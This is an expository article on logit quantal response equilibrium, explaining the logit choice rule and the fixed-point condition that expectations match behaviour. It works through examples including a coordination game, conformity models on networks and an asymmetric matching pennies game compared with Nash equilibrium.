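# When expectations match behaviour: the fixed-point condition in logit games

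## Games, expectations and the logit choice rule

A logit game is a model from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on what others do. Each agent forms expectations about the others and then chooses with some randomness, so an option with a higher expected payoff is more likely to be chosen but never certain. The standard version also requires the expectations to be correct, meaning that agents choose each option with the probability that others expect. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, introduced this combination as quantal response equilibrium ("quantal" because agents pick among separate options, not along a continuous scale) and fitted it to data from laboratory experiments. Whether people's expectations are correct is an empirical question.

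### A game of two friends

A game consists of agents (game theorists usually call them players), the options open to each, and a payoff to each agent for every combination of options. Each agent chooses once, without first seeing the others' choices.

Two friends want to meet but cannot contact each other. Each goes either to the park or to the café. Each gets 1 if they meet in the park, 2 if they meet in the café, and 0 if they miss each other. The payoffs come from an example in Osborne (2005), *Strategic and extensive games*; the story is only meant to make them easier to remember.

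| | Second friend: park | Second friend: café |
|---|---|---|
| **First friend: park** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First friend: café** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The first number in each cell is the first friend's payoff and the second number is the second friend's.

A friend's mixed strategy is a probability distribution over the options, such as the park with probability 1/3 and the café with probability 2/3. It can describe one person tossing a weighted coin, or a large population in which a third of the people always go to the park. Osborne allows both interpretations, and the arithmetic is the same. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) use another interpretation, in which each person makes a definite choice and the probabilities describe how unsure the other person is about it.

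Let q be the probability that the first friend assigns to finding the second in the park. Here, an expectation means a belief about someone else's choice, such as q. The expected payoff of each option is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. The park gives a payoff of 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is q. The café gives a payoff of 2 with probability 1 − q and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 2(1 − q). If q = 1/3, the expected payoff is 1/3 for the park and 4/3 for the café, which is higher by 1.

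### Best response and the two parts of Nash equilibrium

A best response is an option with the highest expected payoff, given the agent's expectations. For the first friend it is the café when q is below 2/3 and the park when q is above 2/3. At exactly 2/3 the two places have the same expected payoff, so either one, or any mixture of them, is a best response. Raising q from 0.66 to 0.67 therefore switches the friend from always choosing the café to always choosing the park.

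Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, defined an equilibrium as a list of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy earns its player the highest expected payoff possible against the others. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. The friends' game has three: both go to the park, both go to the café, or each goes to the park with probability 2/3. In the third, both places have an expected payoff of 2/3, so neither friend can gain by changing strategy.

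That definition packs two requirements into one, and most of what follows depends on keeping them apart. Osborne (2004), in *Nash Equilibrium*, separates them as follows:

1. Each player's choice is a best response to that player's expectations.
2. Those expectations are correct.

Either requirement can hold without the other. A friend who goes to the café because she is sure the other will be there, but finds it empty, has met the first requirement and failed the second. A friend who knows the other is at the café but goes to the park anyway has met only the second.

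The second requirement is more demanding, because nobody tells the players what the others will do. In Osborne's account, they learn it from experience, by playing the same game many times against ever-changing opponents until they know how a typical opponent behaves. Aumann and Brandenburger observe that if each player is rational (maximises expected payoff given their beliefs), knows their own payoffs and knows what the others are choosing, the choices form a Nash equilibrium, so the first friend need not know that the second friend knows. People can also reach an equilibrium by chance, knowing very little.

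When behaviour in an experiment is far from Nash equilibrium, the players may have failed to best-respond, held wrong expectations, or both. It is usually impossible to tell which from the choices alone, but the prisoner's dilemma is an exception. Each of two suspects gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, so informing is the best response to every expectation. In an experiment by Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross that Osborne reports, 78% of choices in the last ten of twenty rounds were the equivalent of informing. Wrong expectations cannot explain the other 22%, so if the participants cared only about their own earnings, some of them were not best-responding. But Osborne points out that a person who stays quiet may care about the other player's payoff, or may not yet have learned the game.

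### Choosing with noise

Psychologists modelled imperfect choice well before game theorists did. In their experiments, people judged which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder. They were nearly always right when the difference was large and erratic when it was small. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) traces the simplest rule of this kind to the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce, who in 1959 made the probability of picking an option equal to its intensity divided by the sum of all the options' intensities. Economists replaced intensity with expected payoff, so options with expected payoffs of 1 and 2 are chosen with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3.

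This ratio rule has two defects when the numbers are payoffs. First, payoffs can be negative, and if two options are worth −1 and 2, the rule gives the first a "probability" of −1. Second, adding the same amount to every payoff in a game changes the ratios, even though it leaves all best responses and Nash equilibria unchanged. Adding 10 to payoffs of 1 and 2, for example, raises the worse option's probability from 1/3 to 11/23.

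Both defects disappear if each expected payoff π gives way to exp(λπ), where λ is a positive number and exp is the exponential function. Exponentials are always positive. A constant added to every payoff multiplies the top and the bottom of the ratio by the same factor, which cancels. The result is the logit rule:

P(option i) = exp(λπᵢ) / [exp(λπ₁) + exp(λπ₂) + … + exp(λπₙ)]

So far this is only a convenient repair.

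### The rule from random payoff shocks

Economists took up the same formula because it also follows from a model of how a person chooses. In what the economist Daniel McFadden called a random utility model, a person's valuation of each option has a systematic part and a random part, and the person takes the option with the highest total. The mathematics is the same whether the random part represents mistakes or private reasons that an observer cannot see. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, traces the idea to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in the 1920s. McFadden's own work on the logit model grew out of Luce's theory, but he says it was prompted by a practical problem of Phoebe Cottingham's about how to analyse the selection of highway routes.

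Suppose an agent has n options with expected payoffs π₁ to πₙ. The agent takes the option with the largest πᵢ + εᵢ/λ, where the εᵢ are random shocks drawn independently from one Gumbel distribution. This distribution is a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, and the probability that a shock is at most z is exp(−exp(−z)). (Older papers use other names: McFadden writes "Weibull" and Yellott "double exponential".) Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, gives a short proof, originally by Holman and Marley, that these assumptions lead to Luce's ratio. In the notation used here, the proof is as follows.

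Multiplying every total by λ does not change which is largest, so the agent takes the option with the largest λπᵢ + εᵢ. Taking exponentials does not change the order either. If vᵢ = exp(λπᵢ) and Yᵢ = exp(−εᵢ), the agent therefore takes the option with the largest vᵢ/Yᵢ, or equivalently the smallest Yᵢ/vᵢ.

Yᵢ exceeds y exactly when εᵢ is below −log y, which has probability exp(−y) by the Gumbel formula. So Yᵢ/vᵢ exceeds t with probability exp(−vᵢt). We can therefore treat Yᵢ/vᵢ as the waiting time for an alarm clock that may ring at any moment, at an average rate of vᵢ per unit of time. Each option has its own clock, and the agent takes the option whose clock rings first.

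For option i to win at time t, its clock must ring at t and all the others must still be silent. The chance of this, added up over all times, is

P(option i) = ∫₀^∞ vᵢ exp(−vᵢt) × ∏ⱼ≠ᵢ exp(−vⱼt) dt = vᵢ / (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)

and with vᵢ = exp(λπᵢ) this is the logit rule.

With two options, the choice of the Gumbel distribution matters very little. Normally distributed shocks give the probit rule, and Yellott cites a table of Luce's in which probit and logit predictions are virtually identical. Some more unusual distributions give the logit formula exactly. But Yellott proved that once experiments include choices among three options as well as pairs, the Gumbel is the only distribution of independent and identically distributed shocks that yields Luce's ratio.

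Because the shocks are independent, the odds between two options under the logit rule depend only on the payoffs of those two options. McFadden illustrates the problem with a bicycle and a pony. Suppose people are evenly split between the two, and a second bicycle is added that differs from the first only in colour. One would expect the pony to keep its half and the bicycles to share the rest, but the logit rule gives each of the three a third. The same problem can arise in a game, because the modeller draws up the list of options. If the café in the friends' game has two doors and the modeller lists each door as a separate option, then with q = 1/3 and λ = 0.2 the total probability of going to the café rises from 0.55 to 0.71, even though only the list has changed.

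### What λ measures

With two options the rule becomes simpler. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(λπ₁) leaves

P(option 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λx)), where x = π₁ − π₂

so that only the difference between the expected payoffs matters. When x is 0 the probability is one half, as it has to be when neither option's shock is more likely to be the larger.

In the friends' game with q = 1/3, the café's expected payoff is higher by x = 1. If λ = 0.2, the first friend goes to the café with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.2)), or about 0.55, which is close to a coin toss. If λ = 2, the probability is 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88. Goeree and colleagues use these two values of λ to draw a flat and a steep response curve. The probabilities differ because the shocks are divided by λ. A Gumbel shock has a standard deviation of about 1.28, which becomes about 6.4 payoff units in the first case, much larger than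 the payoff difference of 1, and about 0.64 in the second.

λ goes by the name of precision. At λ = 0 the payoffs drop out and every option is equally likely, with probability 1/n when there are n of them. As λ grows without limit, the probability of the better-paying option approaches 1 and the agent behaves like a best responder, except that a tie still gives one half at any λ. In between, costly errors are rarer than cheap ones, which a model with a fixed error rate would not deliver.

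λ is not a pure number describing how careful a person is. Because the rule depends on λ times x, paying people in cents rather than dollars multiplies every x by 100, and λ has to fall by the same factor for the predicted choices to stay put. Even with the units held fixed, Goeree and colleagues see no general reason why a value that predicts well in one experiment should do so in another, with different participants and a different way of paying them.

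So far, q = 1/3 has been an arbitrary assumption. Suppose both friends hold that expectation, so that each gives the other a 2/3 chance of being at the café, and that λ = 2 for both. Each then goes to the café with probability 0.88, so both are wrong about each other even though they follow the logit rule exactly. The rule gives choice probabilities for any value of q, but it doesn't specify where the expectations come from.

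## The condition that expectations equal behaviour

The standard model allows only expectations that are right once the agents have responded to them. This excludes cases like that of the two friends, who follow the logit rule but are wrong about each other.

One way to look for such an expectation is to feed the answer back into the rule. If each friend expects the other to go to the park with probability q, the café's expected payoff is higher by 2(1 − q) − q = 2 − 3q. With λ = 2, each friend therefore goes to the park with probability

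1 / (1 + exp(2(2 − 3q)))

A friend who expects the other to be in the park with probability q = 1/3 goes there with probability 0.119. Expecting 0.119 gives 0.036, expecting 0.036 gives 0.022, and with further repetition the probability settles at about 0.020. A friend who expects the other to be in the park 2% of the time therefore goes there 2% of the time. The friends' game is in a logit equilibrium when each chooses the park with probability 0.02 and the café with probability 0.98.

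Each friend allows for a small chance that the other ends up in the wrong place. As part of their original idea, McKelvey and Palfrey assume that players expect one another to choose in this noisy way.

### The condition for any finite game

Take a game with any finite number of agents, each with a finite number of options. Let σᵢⱼ be the probability that agent i chooses option j, and let σ be the full list of these probabilities for all agents and options. Agents choose independently, so the probability of any combination of choices is the product of the separate probabilities. The expected payoff of option j to agent i, πᵢⱼ(σ), now weights every combination of the others' choices by its probability. The consistency condition is

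σᵢⱼ = exp(λπᵢⱼ(σ)) / [exp(λπᵢ₁(σ)) + exp(λπᵢ₂(σ)) + …] for every agent i and option j

or, in short, σ = logit(λ × payoffs(σ)).

Agents' expectations about the others determine the expected payoff of each option, the expected payoffs determine the choice probabilities, and these probabilities must equal the ones everyone expected. On the right-hand side of the equation, σ stands for what agents expect, and on the left it stands for what they do. A solution is called a fixed point, an input that a function returns unchanged.

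The choice probabilities appear on both sides of the formula, so it is not an explicit solution, as Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) point out in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*. Even with two agents and two options, there are four equations for the expected payoffs and four for the choice probabilities, and all eight must hold at once. In the friends' game, the symmetry between the friends reduces the problem to one unknown, but in most games a computer has to search for the solution.

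The letters are swapped in the original literature. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, loosely follow McKelvey and Palfrey in writing π for the probabilities, ū for the expected payoffs and σ for the noisy choice rule, so the condition becomes πᵢⱼ = σᵢⱼ(ūᵢ(π)). Here σ can be any noisy rule that comes from random payoff shocks, and the logit rule is the usual special case. Agents may also differ in precision, each with their own λ.

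The loop does not always reinforce itself as it does for the friends. In an example from the 2018 primer by Goeree and colleagues, two agents choose between a location that gets congested and one that does not. The congested location is worth V − p, where p is the probability that the other agent goes there, and the other location is always worth 0.5. With Luce's ratio rule, the condition is p = (V − p)/(V − p + 0.5). The solution is p = 0.5 when V = 1 and p = 2/3 when V = 5/3.

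Under the logit rule instead of the ratio rule, with V = 5/3 as before and λ = 2, an agent who expects the congested location to be empty (p = 0) goes there with probability 0.91. An agent who is certain of meeting the other there (p = 1) goes with probability 0.58. Neither expectation matches the resulting behaviour, because the more an agent expects to meet the other, the less likely they are to go. Expectation and behaviour agree at p = 0.713. Repeatedly applying the rule from p = 0 still converges to this value, but overshoots it each time, giving 0.91, 0.62, 0.75, 0.70, 0.72 and so on.

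### Why a solution always exists

A graph is enough to prove that the friends' game has a solution. The horizontal axis shows the expected probability q, and the vertical axis shows the resulting probability. On the diagonal, the two are equal. The response curve starts above the diagonal, at 0.018 when q = 0, and ends below it, at 0.881 when q = 1. Since the curve has no breaks, it must cross the diagonal somewhere, and any crossing is a solution.

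Larger games have many probabilities at once, so a curve crossing a line is no longer enough to prove that an equilibrium exists. McKelvey and Palfrey's existence result follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the same idea to any finite number of dimensions. If a continuous function maps a closed, bounded and convex set into itself, it maps at least one point to itself. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points lies inside the set. Without convexity, there may be no such point. For example, turning a ring by a quarter of a circle moves every point on it.

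The proof for the logit rule consists of checking the theorem's requirements.

1. The set contains every possible σ. For an agent with two options, the possible choice distributions form a line segment, for three options a triangle, and for four a solid tetrahedron. Combining these shapes across agents gives a closed and bounded set. It is convex because the average of two probability distributions is also a probability distribution.
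2. The function takes a σ, works out the expected payoffs and applies the logit rule. The results are positive and add up to one for each agent, so they form another σ in the same set.
3. The function is continuous. Each expected payoff is a sum of products of probabilities and fixed numbers, so a small change in σ changes it only slightly. The exponential function is continuous too, and the denominator of the logit rule is never zero.

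Brouwer's theorem then guarantees a σ that the function leaves unchanged, which is a logit equilibrium.

Noise helps by making choice probabilities continuous. A best responder in the friends' game jumps from the café to the park as q passes 2/3, so the same argument does not apply directly to best responses. The argument does not depend on the Gumbel distribution. Goeree and colleagues' 2005 paper states the existence result for any payoff shocks that have a probability density and a mean of zero and are independent across agents. The shocks to one agent's different options need not be independent of each other.

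The theorem gives no method for finding the solution, and there may be more than one.

### The conformity model

The condition is much simpler when a large population chooses between two options and each person cares only about the average choice. Brock and Durlauf (2001) studied such a population in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I*. Its members want to behave as others do but choose without coordinating.

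Suppose commuters in a town choose every morning between cycling, coded +1, and driving, coded −1. The mean choice m is 1 if everyone cycles, −1 if everyone drives, and 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 if three quarters cycle. In general, the share who cycle is (1 + m)/2.

A commuter's payoff from choice s, apart from the random shock, is

(h + J mᵉ) s

Here h is the private preference, which is positive for someone who likes cycling for its own sake. J is the strength of conformity, and mᵉ is the mean choice the commuter expects of the others. If J is positive, cycling becomes more attractive as the commuter expects more cyclists.

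The conformity term J mᵉ s also follows from a more natural description, in which the commuter loses (J/2)(s − mᵉ)², a penalty that grows with the distance between the commuter's choice and the expected average. Expanding −(J/2)(s − mᵉ)² gives J mᵉ s − (J/2)(1 + (mᵉ)²), because s² is 1 for both options. The second term is the same whether the commuter cycles or drives, so it does not affect the choice.

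Cycling is worth h + J mᵉ and driving is worth −(h + J mᵉ), a difference of 2(h + J mᵉ). Let a = λ(h + J mᵉ). The logit rule gives

P(cycle) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2a))

and the mean choice is twice this probability minus one:

m = (1 − exp(−2a)) / (1 + exp(−2a)) = tanh(a) = tanh(λ(h + J mᵉ))

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through 0 at a = 0. Setting the expected mean equal to the resulting mean gives the consistency condition for the conformity model:

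m = tanh(λ(h + J m))

Brock and Durlauf call a solution of this kind a self-consistent mean.

The friends' game fits the same formula. With the café as +1 and the park as −1, a friend who expects the other's mean choice to be mᵉ expects the other to choose the park with probability q = (1 − mᵉ)/2. The café's advantage, 2 − 3q, is then 0.5 + 1.5mᵉ, which equals 2(h + J mᵉ) with h = 0.25 and J = 0.75. The private preference h is positive because meeting at the café has a higher payoff, and the conformity strength J is positive because the friends want to be in the same place. At λ = 2 the solution is m = 0.959, which means each friend chooses the café with probability 0.98.

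### Closing the model

As with the friends' q, the logit rule only gives a response to each possible mᵉ, so the model is incomplete until the modeller adds a rule for how people form mᵉ. Commuters might expect this morning's traffic to look like yesterday's. They might instead assume that everyone else tosses a coin, which makes mᵉ zero and the mean choice tanh(λh), so conformity has no effect. Requiring mᵉ to equal m is another possible rule. Haile and colleagues describe quantal response equilibrium as a model of error-prone decisions completed by rational expectations, which are expectations that agree with the model's own predictions.

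A numerical example shows how restrictive the rule is. Let h = 0, so that nobody has a private preference, and let J = 1 and λ = 1.5. If all commuters expect a mean choice of 0.5, they expect 75% of the town to cycle. Their responses have a mean of tanh(1.5 × 0.5) = 0.635, which means that 82% cycle. The expectation of 0.5 is therefore inconsistent. Substituting each result for the previous expectation gives the following sequence:

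| Expected mean choice | Resulting mean choice | Share who cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.635 | 82% |
| 0.635 | 0.741 | 87% |
| 0.741 | 0.805 | 90% |
| 0.805 | 0.836 | 92% |
| … | … | … |
| 0.859 | 0.859 | 93% |

Near the end, each step closes about 60% of the remaining gap. The gap is zero at 0.859, where commuters expect 93% of the town to cycle and 93% do.

The substitutions are a way to solve the equation. They need not describe how real commuters learn, since in the model everyone chooses once and holds the right expectation from the beginning. The result also depends on the starting point. Starting at −0.5 leads to −0.859, where most commuters drive.

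Even in equilibrium, the town's mean choice varies around 0.859 from morning to morning. Each commuter's shock is private, so the others' expectations can be correct only about the probability of each choice. In a town of 100 commuters, the mean typically differs from 0.859 by about 0.05 on a given morning. In a town of 10,000, the difference is about 0.005. Brock and Durlauf prove laws of large numbers for populations of this kind, which allow a modeller to treat m as a single number. With only two friends, the other's choice is always +1 or −1, never the expected 0.959, so one meeting could not reveal whether the expectation was right.

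### Agreement and correctness

People can all hold the same expectation and all be wrong. Leonidov (2024), in *Likelihood Equilibria in the Ising Game*, provides a way to separate the assumptions that the consistency condition combines. The Ising game is another name for a noisy choice between two options in which agents influence one another, after a model of magnets in physics whose elements each point in one of two directions. Leonidov begins with agents who may hold any expectations at all, and three different statements can then be true of them:

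- **Response:** each agent's choice probabilities follow from that agent's own expectations through the logit rule.
- **Agreement:** the agents hold the same expectation about any given agent's choice.
- **Correctness:** that expectation equals the agent's actual mean choice.

The response condition can hold whether or not expectations are correct. The commuters who all expected 0.5 and produced 0.635 satisfied response and agreement but not correctness. Correctness implies agreement, because if everyone's expectations about a person are correct, they must be the same.

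The difference between agreement and correctness is easy to miss in the equations. For agents in general, Leonidov defines quantal response equilibrium by requiring that an agent's expectation of their own choice equal every other agent's expectation of it. This agreement amounts to correctness if the mean choice an agent expects of themselves is the one that the logit rule gives for them. The earlier *Ising Game on Graphs* (Leonidov, Savvateev and Semenov, 2021) states the requirement directly as correctness, with the probability that an agent chooses an option equal to the probability that each neighbour expects.

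For a large population in which everyone influences everyone, Leonidov's 2024 paper reaches the conformity model in separate steps. Since nothing distinguishes one agent from another, he assumes that their expectations lie close to a common value mᵉ. He then calculates two quantities: m^eq, the mean choice that is most likely to occur, and E[m], the average of all possible mean choices weighted by their probabilities. Both come out as tanh(λ(h + J mᵉ)), whatever mᵉ is. For the commuters who expect 0.5, both are 0.635. Leonidov then writes

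m^eq = E[m] = mᵉ

The first equality holds in large populations, even when everyone's expectations are badly wrong. The second is the consistency condition, which Leonidov introduces as "an additional assumption". Without it, the calculation gives a prediction for every value of mᵉ but no way to choose among them.

The assumption that everyone shares a common expectation mᵉ also matters. Small differences between agents' expectations nearly cancel out in a large population, but large ones do not. With h = 0, J = 1 and λ = 1.5 as before, suppose that half the commuters expect a mean choice of 0.92 and the other half expect 0.08. The first group's mean choice is tanh(1.38) = 0.88 and the second group's is tanh(0.12) = 0.12, so the overall mean is 0.50. The average expectation is also 0.50. A researcher who compared the two averages would find that they match, although no commuter has the right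 expectation and 0.50 does not solve the consistency condition. Checking whether expectations match behaviour therefore requires knowing how expectations vary between people as well as their average.

### Agents on a network

Most people pay attention to some people more than others. Leonidov and colleagues place the agents on a network and let each one respond only to those linked to them. For the logit rule the condition is

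mᵢ = tanh(λ(hᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ mⱼ)) for every agent i

where mᵢ is agent i's mean choice, hᵢ is agent i's private preference, and the sum runs over the agents j whose choices affect agent i, each with their own strength Jᵢⱼ. There is now one equation per agent, and an agent needs a correct expectation for each neighbour. If everyone is linked to everyone with strength J/N in a large population of N alike agents, the sum becomes J m and the equation becomes Brock and Durlauf's. Leonidov and colleagues use this to show that the equilibria of the conformity model are quantal response equilibria.

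Consider a star, in which one central agent has links to four outer agents who have no links to each other. Let λ = 1, h = 0.2 for everyone and J = 0.5 for every link. The two equations are

m_centre = tanh(0.2 + 4 × 0.5 × m_outer) and m_outer = tanh(0.2 + 0.5 × m_centre)

and the solution is 0.867 for the centre and 0.560 for each outer agent. All five have the same preferences, but the centre feels the pull of four neighbours. An outer agent needs to know only what the centre will do. One who expected the centre to behave like the average of all five agents, 0.622, would have a mean choice of 0.47 instead of 0.56.

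This difference depends on adding up the neighbours' influences. If agents respond to the average instead, every agent in the star, including the centre, has a mean choice of 0.365. Leonidov and colleagues regard the scaling as a matter of choice, and use the sum because it leads to the results physicists already have for magnets on networks.

When the network is random, tracking every link is impractical. Leonidov and colleagues approximate the network by replacing the actual links with the probability that any two agents are linked, and they assume that agents with the same number of links behave alike. The mean choice of an agent with k links is then tanh(λ(h + J k m_w)), where m_w is the mean choice of a typical neighbour. This average gives more weight to agents with many links, because they are neighbours of more agents.

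Suppose that half the agents have one link and half have three, with λ, h and J as before. Three out of every four link ends belong to the better-connected half, so m_w gives that half a weight of 0.75. In the solution, the mean choice is 0.536 for agents with one link and 0.885 for agents with three. The population average is 0.710, but the average neighbour's choice is 0.797. If agents correctly expected 0.797 from their neighbours, a researcher who compared their expectations with the population average would wrongly conclude that they expected too much. Any test of the condition must therefore first establish whose behaviour the expectations are about.

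### When a mean is not enough

The conformity model reduces expectations to one number for two reasons. First, there are only two options, and an agent with mean choice m chooses +1 with probability (1 + m)/2, so m determines the whole choice distribution. Second, the payoff changes in proportion to the others' average choice, so the expected payoff depends only on the expected average.

If payoffs are not linear, an agent may respond differently to two situations with the same mean choice. Suppose a commuter enjoys cycling only if two particular colleagues both cycle. If each colleague independently cycles with probability 1/2, both cycle with probability 1/4. If one always cycles and the other always drives, they never both cycle. Their mean choice is 0 in both cases, but the commuter's expected payoff differs, so the commuter needs an expectation about each colleague. The general condition,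 σ = logit(λ × payoffs(σ)), covers this case because σ contains every agent's probabilities.

With more than two options, the mean loses information even when payoffs are linear. If the town adds a bus and codes it as 0, then everyone taking the bus gives a mean of 0, and so does half the town cycling while the other half drives. *Multinomial Choice with Social Interactions* extends the approach to any finite number of options with a logit rule that has one term per option. In the simplest form of such a model, option l is worth hₗ + J pₗ, where pₗ is the expected share choosing it, and the condition is

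pₗ = exp(λ(hₗ + J pₗ)) / [exp(λ(h₁ + J p₁)) + exp(λ(h₂ + J p₂)) + …] for every option l

The probability of each choice depends on the expected shares of all the choices. Suppose every hₗ is 0, λJ = 4, and a commuter expects half the town to cycle. If the commuter expects the other half to drive and nobody to take the bus, the probability of cycling is 0.47. If the commuter expects the other half to split equally between car and bus, it is 0.58, because neither alternative is expected to be as popular as cycling.

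## How the logit condition differs from Nash equilibrium

Nash equilibrium and logit equilibrium both require correct expectations. The only difference is that agents in a logit equilibrium respond to their expectations using the logit rule instead of best-responding.

Both logit and Nash equilibrium assume that players' expectations are correct. The logit model attributes any departure from Nash entirely to noisy responses, so a better fit to an experiment is not evidence that the participants held wrong expectations. The expectations usually differ between the two models because they have to match different behaviour.

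### Matching pennies with one large prize

Row chooses Up or Down, and Column chooses Left or Right. Row wins at (Up, Left) and (Down, Right), and Column wins in the other two cells. Every win pays 1, except that Row gets 9 at (Up, Left).

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 9, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Down** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Let q be the probability of Up and p the probability of Left. Row expects 9p from Up and 1 − p from Down. Column expects 1 − q from Left and q from Right.

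No pair of definite choices is a Nash equilibrium, because the loser in each cell would gain by switching. Both agents must therefore mix, and a best responder mixes only between options with equal expected payoffs. These are equal for Column when q = 0.5, and for Row when 9p = 1 − p, which gives p = 0.1. In the only Nash equilibrium, Row plays Up with probability 0.5 and Column plays Left with probability 0.1.

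With λ = 1, the logit equilibrium has to satisfy

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(10p − 1))) and p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1 − 2q)))

and the solution is q = 0.894 and p = 0.313. To check it, start with a Column who expects Up with probability 0.894. Left is then worth 0.106 and Right 0.894, a difference of 0.787, so the logit rule gives Left a probability of 1/(1 + exp(0.787)) = 0.313. A Row who expects 0.313 values Up at 2.82 and Down at 0.69, and goes Up with probability 0.894.

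Column's expectation is exactly right, yet Column still plays the worse option 31% of the time. Column earns 0.65 on average, but would earn 0.89 by always playing Right. An observer who saw only the choices might well conclude that Column had misjudged Row. In the Nash equilibrium, mixing doesn't lower Column's payoff, because both options in the mix earn the same.

Noise can move choice probabilities away from even odds as well as towards them. Row plays Up with probability 0.5 both in the Nash equilibrium and when choosing entirely at random, but this probability reaches 0.894 at intermediate noise levels. This happens because Column's noise raises the probability of Left from 0.1 to 0.313, and Row, who expects this, finds Up far more attractive than Down.

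In other games, the logit equilibrium does move choice probabilities closer to equal. Goeree and colleagues give the example of two people who earn something only if they choose different options. The one who gets the option both prefer earns 6, and the other earns 2. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, each picks the less attractive option with probability 0.25. In the logit equilibrium with λ = 0.4, this probability rises to about 0.4.

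The gap can also be very large. In the traveller's dilemma, two people each claim a sum of money, both receive the lower claim, and whoever claimed less gets a bonus at the other's expense. The Nash equilibrium is the lowest possible claim, but Goeree and colleagues (2005) note that for some payoffs the logit equilibrium puts almost all the probability near the highest.

### Whose payoff moves whose choices

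Suppose Row's large prize changes from 9 to X. Column's payoffs stay the same, so Column is still indifferent only when q = 0.5. Row's Nash probability therefore does not depend on Row's own prize. Only Column's probability of playing Left changes, to 1/(X + 1), which keeps Row indifferent.

Under the logit rule X enters Row's own payoff difference, which is (X + 1)p − 1, and Row responds to it directly. With λ = 1 the two equilibria compare as follows:

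| Row's prize at Up and Left | Nash: Up | Nash: Left | Logit: Up | Logit: Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.722 | 0.391 |
| 9 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.894 | 0.313 |
| 19 | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.989 | 0.273 |

Economists call this the own-payoff effect. Most people would probably expect it without any theory, and laboratory experiments have found it.

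The effect doesn't depend on the logit formula. Goeree and colleagues prove it under any regular noise rule, for a version of the game in which the loser pays 1. A rule is regular if it gives every option a positive probability, changes smoothly, makes an option more likely when its payoff rises, and makes options with higher payoffs more likely than those with lower ones. The proof uses two curves. Row's probability of Up rises with the probability of Left, and Column's probability of Left falls with the probability of Up, so the curves cross once. A larger prize makes Up more likely at every probability of Left, which shifts Row's curve and moves the crossing point along Column's curve to more Up and less Left.

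The same reasoning limits what any regular rule can predict. In the game with a prize of 9, Row favours Up exactly when the probability of Left is above 0.1, and Column favours Right exactly when the probability of Up is above 0.5. Under a regular rule, each player chooses the favoured action more often, so the probability of Up must be at least 0.5 and the probability of Left must lie between 0.1 and 0.5. That region covers a fifth of all possible pairs. The logit rule alone can produce every pair inside it if Row and Column may each have their own λ, but only a curve through it if they share a single λ.

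### What happens as λ grows

Along that curve, higher precision first takes Row further from the Nash equilibrium and then brings Row back.

| λ | Up | Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.831 | 0.418 |
| 1 | 0.894 | 0.313 |
| 2 | 0.861 | 0.191 |
| 5 | 0.702 | 0.117 |
| 10 | 0.607 | 0.104 |
| 100 | 0.511 | 0.100 |

McKelvey and Palfrey proved that, in general, if logit equilibria converge as λ grows, their limit is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose that, at the limit, one option pays less than another by some amount d. Because expected payoffs change continuously, the difference is at least d/2 once λ is large enough. The odds of choosing the worse option over the better one are then at most exp(−λd/2), which goes to zero. In the limit, only best responses have positive probability, and expectations are correct because they were correct at every λ, so both requirements of a Nash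 equilibrium hold.

Not every Nash equilibrium is a limit of logit equilibria. If the café in the example of the two friends closes, meeting there pays 0 and meeting in the park still pays 1. Both going to the café is still a Nash equilibrium, because a friend who is sure that the other is there gains nothing by going to the park alone. But if each friend goes to the park with probability p, the expected payoff is p from the park and 0 from the café, so the logit condition is p = 1/(1 + exp(−λp)). Even a small chance that the other friend is in the park is a reason to go there, so the right-hand side is never below one half, and no sequence of logit equilibria approaches the Nash equilibrium at the café.

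A small change in payoffs can undo this exclusion. If meeting at the café pays 0.1 and λ is 100, there is a logit equilibrium in which each friend goes to the park with a probability of about 0.00005. If the payoff is 0.01 and λ is 10,000, the probability is smaller still. *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Solan and Solan that covers the general case. Every Nash equilibrium is a limit of logit equilibria if the payoffs may differ from those of the game by amounts that vanish as λ grows.

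In a strict Nash equilibrium, any change of choice makes an agent worse off. Yi (1999), in *A Quantal Response Equilibrium Model of Order Statistic Games*, points out that such an equilibrium is always a limit of logit equilibria as λ goes to infinity. When expectations are close to a strict equilibrium, each agent's equilibrium option is better than the others by some minimum amount. If λ is large enough, the logit responses to any expectations in a small region around the equilibrium stay inside that region, so Brouwer's theorem, applied to the region, gives a logit equilibrium there.

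### The middle solution of the conformity model

With the café open again and offering a payoff of 2, the friends' game has three Nash equilibria, and each is the limit of logit equilibria as λ grows. At λ = 10, the probability of choosing the park is almost 0, 0.694 or almost 1 in the three logit equilibria. The middle value approaches 2/3, the probability in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

The conformity model behaves in the same way. When it has three solutions, the middle one approaches the mixed Nash equilibrium as λ grows, whether or not the private preference h is zero. The mixed Nash equilibrium makes the two options equally good, so it has h + Jm = 0, or m = −h/J. Applying the inverse of tanh to both sides of m = tanh(λ(h + Jm)) gives

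h + Jm = artanh(m)/λ

As long as m stays away from −1 and +1, artanh(m) is bounded and the right-hand side goes to zero.

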